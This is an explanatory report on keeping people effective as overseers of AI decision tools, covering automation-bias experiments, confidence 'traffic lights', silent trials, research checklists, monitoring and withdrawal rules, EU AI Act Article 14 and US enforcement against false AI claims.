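The trivia players could mute an AI teammate. In one round, an AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the AI for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting earned extra points for eight of the nine teams. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost the team points. One strong team muted its AIs too aggressively and lost the benefit of their correct answers.

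### Traffic lights for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether a nudge combining a stated accuracy with a signal for each case would protect physicians from flawed AI advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI were given six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The design partly follows the group's 2025 trial, in which similar errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, but this time all the physicians could see flawed advice.

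Physicians in the nudge group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. Three language models from different companies supplied the ratings. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, the light was to be set as follows:

- red if the three models' average confidence in the recommendation was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy
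- orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100%
- green if it was 100%

Qazi and colleagues report that the nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders didn't know which group a physician was in. The result is encouraging because the participants were doctors doing something close to their own work, and the researchers measured their reasoning rather than their opinion of the AI. But the interval is wide, and the true benefit could be too small to matter.

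The lights may have raised scores without helping physicians tell good advice from bad. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the AI was probably wrong in most of its disagreements with competent physicians. Even a banner that made physicians suspicious of every recommendation could therefore raise their scores. The same suspicion might lower their scores if the system were wrong in only one case in 20. Because the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, we can't tell whether the nudge also made physicians less likely to follow the correct recommendations. We also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure in this trial.

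The planted errors may also have been easier for the rating models to catch than ordinary ones. If ChatGPT makes a mistake because many medical texts contain it, the other models may make it too, and the light could turn green. Before buying such a system, a hospital could check the lights against real mistakes from its own records.

### When two AIs agree

The traffic light relies on several AIs rarely making the same mistake. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%, so when they agree they are right 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 75% of the time. A person who sees two matching answers can't tell which case applies.

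In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, an AI combined an assessment of a car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications, and some people could see both. The researchers chose cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. People who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more, even though it was no more accurate in those cases. Seeing them disagree didn't change people's decisions. Agreement often does indicate accuracy, so it was reasonable to expect that here, and the experiment is better evidence that agreement is persuasive than that people judged poorly. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict implies for accuracy.

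Agreement was more informative in the trivia tournaments. Each team gave an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates and then decided. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%, better than if teams had always used the better of the two AIs' answers on each question. Teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have, but in more than 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

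An AI that agreed with the players could also mislead them. If a team's first answer was wrong and one AI repeated it, the team failed to adopt a correct AI answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But the team saw two of three answers match, and sticking with the majority would often be sensible.

These results come from 23 players and questions written to be hard for people and AIs in different ways. The researchers did not control when the AIs agreed, so harder questions may explain some of the errors. A researcher who watched recordings of the games found that teams were right every time they cited the AIs' agreement as their reason for revising an answer. This is hard to reconcile with the cases where teams relied on agreement and were wrong, unless those teams gave other reasons or none. The AIs' agreement seems to have been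 a good guide on most questions but misleading on a few.

Comparing the AIs' stated confidence was a poor alternative, as teams were right 52.3% of the time when they relied on it. One system may be less accurate when it states 93% confidence than another is at 87%, so the comparison makes sense only if both are calibrated first.

The benefits office can measure how often two models are right when they agree by running both on old claims. If they agree on 800 of 1,000 claims and are wrong on 40 of those, a clerk can expect their shared answer to be right about 95% of the time. If they are wrong on 160, it will be right only about 80% of the time. If the first model is right that often on its own, a matching answer from the second gives her no reason to be more confident.

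## What checks can an institution or a government impose?

A clerk can't test a model on old claims unless her office gives her the records, and by the time she sees a score, the office has usually paid for the software. The office can check the model before buying it, before using it and while it is in use. Governments can require some of these checks and punish vendors for false statements.

### Questions for the vendor

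Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan policy brief, lists six groups of questions for public bodies that are considering an AI product. In short:

- What does the company claim, and how convincing is its evidence?
- Has anyone independent evaluated the product, and can the organisation test it before committing?
- Where do the data come from, and do they represent the people the organisation serves?
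- What will the product cost, including the staff time needed to oversee it?
- Could a simpler process do the job without AI?
- How would the organisation suffer if the product failed?

A buyer may struggle to get an answer to the second question. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 commercially available AI devices that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and eight had only one validation study. Of the 131 studies reviewed, 50 were independent of the manufacturer, and only 35 reported which version of the model they had tested. A hospital could therefore find a good study of a device and still not know whether it applies to the version on sale.

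Coyne's list is better at preventing a bad purchase than at encouraging a good one, because it includes no question about the harm done by the process already in place. Coyne argues for the list but reports no evidence that organisations make better purchases when they ask these questions.

The office can measure how much a model improves on a simpler alternative. Suppose it can investigate 500 of its 10,000 claims a year, and 10% of claims end in an overpayment. It uses last year's claims to compare three ways of choosing the 500. Picking at random finds 50 overpayments, a rule that picks claims with a recent address change and no payslip finds 150, and the vendor's model finds 170. The vendor can truthfully say that its model does more than three times as well as chance, but the model finds only 20 more overpayments than the office's own rule. If each overpayment costs $1,500, those 20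 are worth $30,000, and a $50,000 licence loses money. If the model had found 250, the extra 100 would be worth $150,000, well above the price of the licence. If the office writes its rule after looking at last year's outcomes, the rule will look better than it is.

Comparisons like this overturned the published claims about civil-war models and Google Flu Trends, which is good evidence that they can expose a weak model. No one knows how often they change what an institution buys.

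### Silent trials

A model that passes these tests can still fail when the office connects it to live data. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) define a silent trial as one in which a finished model runs on live cases in the place where people will use it, but decision-makers never see its output.

Suppose the vendor tests the overpayment model on 1,000 archived claims. The model flags 100, and 60 of those ended in an overpayment. One of its inputs is the income that the employer confirmed, which every archived claim contains. On a new claim, the employer's reply often arrives a week after the model has produced its score. The office runs the model silently on 1,000 new claims, with these results:

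| | Claims | Flagged | Flagged and overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer has replied | 700 | 70 | 42 |
| No reply yet, so the software enters an income of zero | 300 | 150 | 20 |
| All new claims | 1,000 | 220 | 62 |

Only 28% of the flags are right, compared with 60% in the vendor's test. The office would need a year to learn the 28% figure, but it would notice a problem in the first week because the model flags more than twice as many claims as expected.

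*DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models on live hospital records, mentions another fault that a silent trial can uncover. Developers sometimes choose test cases using facts that nobody knows at the time of prediction. For example, the vendor might have left out claims that applicants later withdrew, but the model will have to score such claims when they arrive. The office can also use the trial to choose the score above which someone should act, one of the uses listed in *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025).

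*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC on held-out images was 0.90. When the researchers ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and a different share had the problem on the right side, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

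Without the trial, the hospital could have put a useless model into its clinics. If it had given up when the model scored 0.50, it would have lost a model that was worth improving. Even the final version has the obvious weakness that it flagged 46% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery, along with 97% of those that did. In the second trial, that meant about four false alarms for every correct flag.

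That benefit was measured, but for only one model. According to Campanella and colleagues, a recent review found 75 silent trials of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the reviewers found no formal guidelines for such trials, and that some trials used measures with little clinical value. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidelines, wants silent trials to become mandatory. The argument for a mandate rests on cases like Toronto's, because no one has compared hospitals that require such trials with hospitals that don't.

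A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the predictions, because staff never see them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore recommends following it with a small study with clinicians and then a randomised trial against ordinary practice. Each stage takes time, and if the model is better than the clerks, a year-long silent trial delays better decisions by a year. The benefits office could compromise by running the model silently for a month to check its inputs and count its flags, then using it on a limited number of claims while waiting for outcomes.

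### Checklists for published research

A small office may be unable to run a trial and have to rely on published studies. Journals can make these more reliable by requiring researchers to disclose more. Kapoor and Narayanan designed a form for this called a model info sheet, available from Princeton University. It requires researchers to argue that no test data influenced the training, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases come from the population they are making claims about.

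Kapoor and Narayanan say that these sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four flawed civil-war papers, although nobody could have found it by reading the papers. But they already knew about the errors from the code, so this doesn't show that the original researchers would have exposed their own mistakes. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that readers can verify a sheet only by reproducing the results, and that completing one takes some expertise in machine learning. A political scientist who doesn't know that filling in missing values for the training and test data together causes leakage may sincerely write that her test data are clean.

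*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist that covers more than leakage. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, which are arranged in eight groups. Authors have to justify their choice of baselines, for example, give a margin of uncertainty for their results, and name the settings in which they don't expect their findings to hold. They also have to share their code and data where they can, so that others can check their answers. Checking can be slow. Two editors of a journal issue on the Fragile Families Challenge spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from the authors' code and data, and succeeded with seven.

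#### Whether checklists change practice

Most of the evidence comes from other checklists. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data in 2018, and over 75% did so in 2019, after the conference introduced a checklist. The conference also adopted a policy on sharing code that year, so the checklist may not account for the whole increase. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites a medical review which found that a checklist for randomised trials made reports more complete.

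A randomised experiment had less encouraging results. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) divided 1,689 manuscripts about animal experiments into two groups. The journal, PLOS ONE, asked authors in one group to complete a checklist showing where they had reported each required detail. No published paper in either group reported everything. Reporting improved on only one of the checklist's 38 parts, how the animals were kept, where it rose from 52% to 74%. The great difficulty of full compliance doesn't explain why the other 37 parts failed to improve.

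At PLOS ONE, nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Hair and her co-authors cite better results from a group of Nature journals, which made a different checklist compulsory when authors revised their papers. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that enforcement matters.

Researchers can also complete a compulsory checklist carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from papers at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. They judged 44.9% of the explanations given for answering "no" to be poor or in bad faith, and found contradictory answers in 6% of the checklists. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) adds that someone who has fabricated results can fill in REFORMS as easily as the shorter NeurIPS checklist.

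REFORMS may reduce leakage, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) objects that REFORMS did not keep leaked results out of later summaries of the research. This is a little unfair, because many of the studies in a summary published in 2025 would be older than REFORMS. The paper instead proposes software that blocks any step that would cause leakage, which would protect even researchers who don't recognise the mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that checklists won't help without a change of culture.

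### Monitoring and withdrawal

The REFORMS checklist is for scientific claims. Kapoor and his co-authors think that when an organisation uses a model for its own decisions, seeing whether the predictions come true is a better test than any checklist. The benefits office can do this by saving every score and the model's version on the day the model produces the score, then comparing the scores with the outcomes a year later.

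Before the outcomes arrive, the office can also look for drift, which is a change in the claims or in how they lead to overpayments. If the share of self-employed applicants doubles in March, the office knows that its old test results may no longer apply. But some changes do not appear in the inputs. For example, a new income rule could make overpayments more common among applicants who look just like last year's.

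Using a model can also distort the records needed to check it. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates this for models that predict the results of blood tests so that doctors can skip unnecessary ones. Skipped tests have no results, so the hospital can compute the model's accuracy only from the tests doctors still order, and that figure may be wrong for patients in general. The office has a similar problem with claims it investigates and corrects. One solution is to process a random tenth of the high-scoring claims as if they had no score. This would let some overpayments through, but without such a sample the office can't tell whether the high scores are right.

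The office also needs to decide in advance what result would make it stop using the model. Otherwise the manager who bought it can find an excuse for almost any bad year. In the earlier example, referring a claim was worthwhile only if the chance of an overpayment was above 80%. Suppose 200 claims with a score of 90% go through ordinary processing each year. If the scores are right, about 180 of them will end in an overpayment. The table gives the chance that the office suspends the model under each of two rules.

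| True rate of overpayment at a score of 90% | Suspend if fewer than 170 are overpaid | Suspend if fewer than 160 are overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | under 1% |
| 85% | 45% | 2% |
| 80% | 96% | 46% |
| 75% | over 99% | 94% |

The second rule would stop the model less than half the time when the true rate has fallen to 80% and referrals no longer do any good, even though 160 of 200 is exactly 80%. The first rule would almost always stop that model, but in almost half of all years it would also suspend a model with a true rate of 85%, which is still useful. More claims would reduce both errors.

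Suspending a model helps only if the office has something better to use instead. A model that has become less accurate may still be more accurate than the clerks, in which case recalibrating it makes more sense. The office can keep running a suspended model without using its predictions, to see whether its accuracy recovers.

The case for monitoring rests more on argument and individual failures than on measured effects. Google Flu Trends overestimated flu for most of two years while official figures were available to correct it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI after development, maps the studies instead of combining them into one estimate because they differ so much in design and terminology. Withdrawal rules have even less evidence behind them.

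### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits or to reclaim payments, so the overpayment model would probably be classed as high-risk.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

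Developers do not have to comply yet. The duties for stand-alone systems like the benefits model were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU's Omnibus law amended the Act in July and postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus*. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, lists human oversight under Article 14 among the duties the original proposal would delay.

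There are therefore no results yet from enforcing Article 14, and the experiments give some reason to doubt that it will work. A developer might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning and a training course, but physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still scored 14 points lower when the AI's advice contained errors. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

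### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. His argument has three steps:

1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms in sensitive decisions as long as a person oversees them.
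2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this job well. They follow bad predictions and override good ones.
3. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. Officials can point to the human overseer as a safeguard, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on her instead of on the people who built or bought the system.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

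The second step has considerable support. In one bail system, for example, about 90% of judges did worse than the formula when they overruled it. But overseers can be useful even if they aren't good on average. In Allegheny County, child-welfare workers were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. The fault arose while the county was using the model, so no review before adoption could have caught it. Overseers may also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as hearing an appeal or explaining a decision to the applicant.

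The third step, that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems, is plausible but largely unmeasured. Showing it would require comparing similar agencies with and without such rules. Green's remedy has also had little testing, and an agency could write its justification as carelessly as some researchers fill in checklists.

Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight, and his demand for evidence is reasonable. The benefits office could meet it by giving clerks 200 practice claims, 40 of them with scores it knows are badly wrong. If the clerks catch 30 of the 40 and rarely overrule a correct score, the office has a reason to rely on them. If they catch only four, it should not present their review to applicants as a safeguard.

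### US action against false claims

Two American agencies have acted against false claims about AI under ordinary laws against deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, brought a case against Workado, a company that advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general text, because the model worked properly only on academic writing. In August 2025 the FTC finalised an order that forbids Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations.

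The investment adviser Delphia said that it used machine learning and its clients' data to predict which companies were about to succeed. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment firms, found that Delphia had not used the data in this way. In March 2024 Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

Both cases relied on general laws that still apply in late 2026, not on a special law about AI. The FTC did cancel an order against Rytr in December 2025, but that order concerned what customers might do with Rytr's writing tool, which could produce fake reviews. Workado's order concerned a claim about accuracy.

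These cases may deter other vendors, but that effect has not been measured, and $225,000 is a small sum for a large company. They also offer little protection against true figures that mislead buyers, such as 90% accuracy on a rare outcome.
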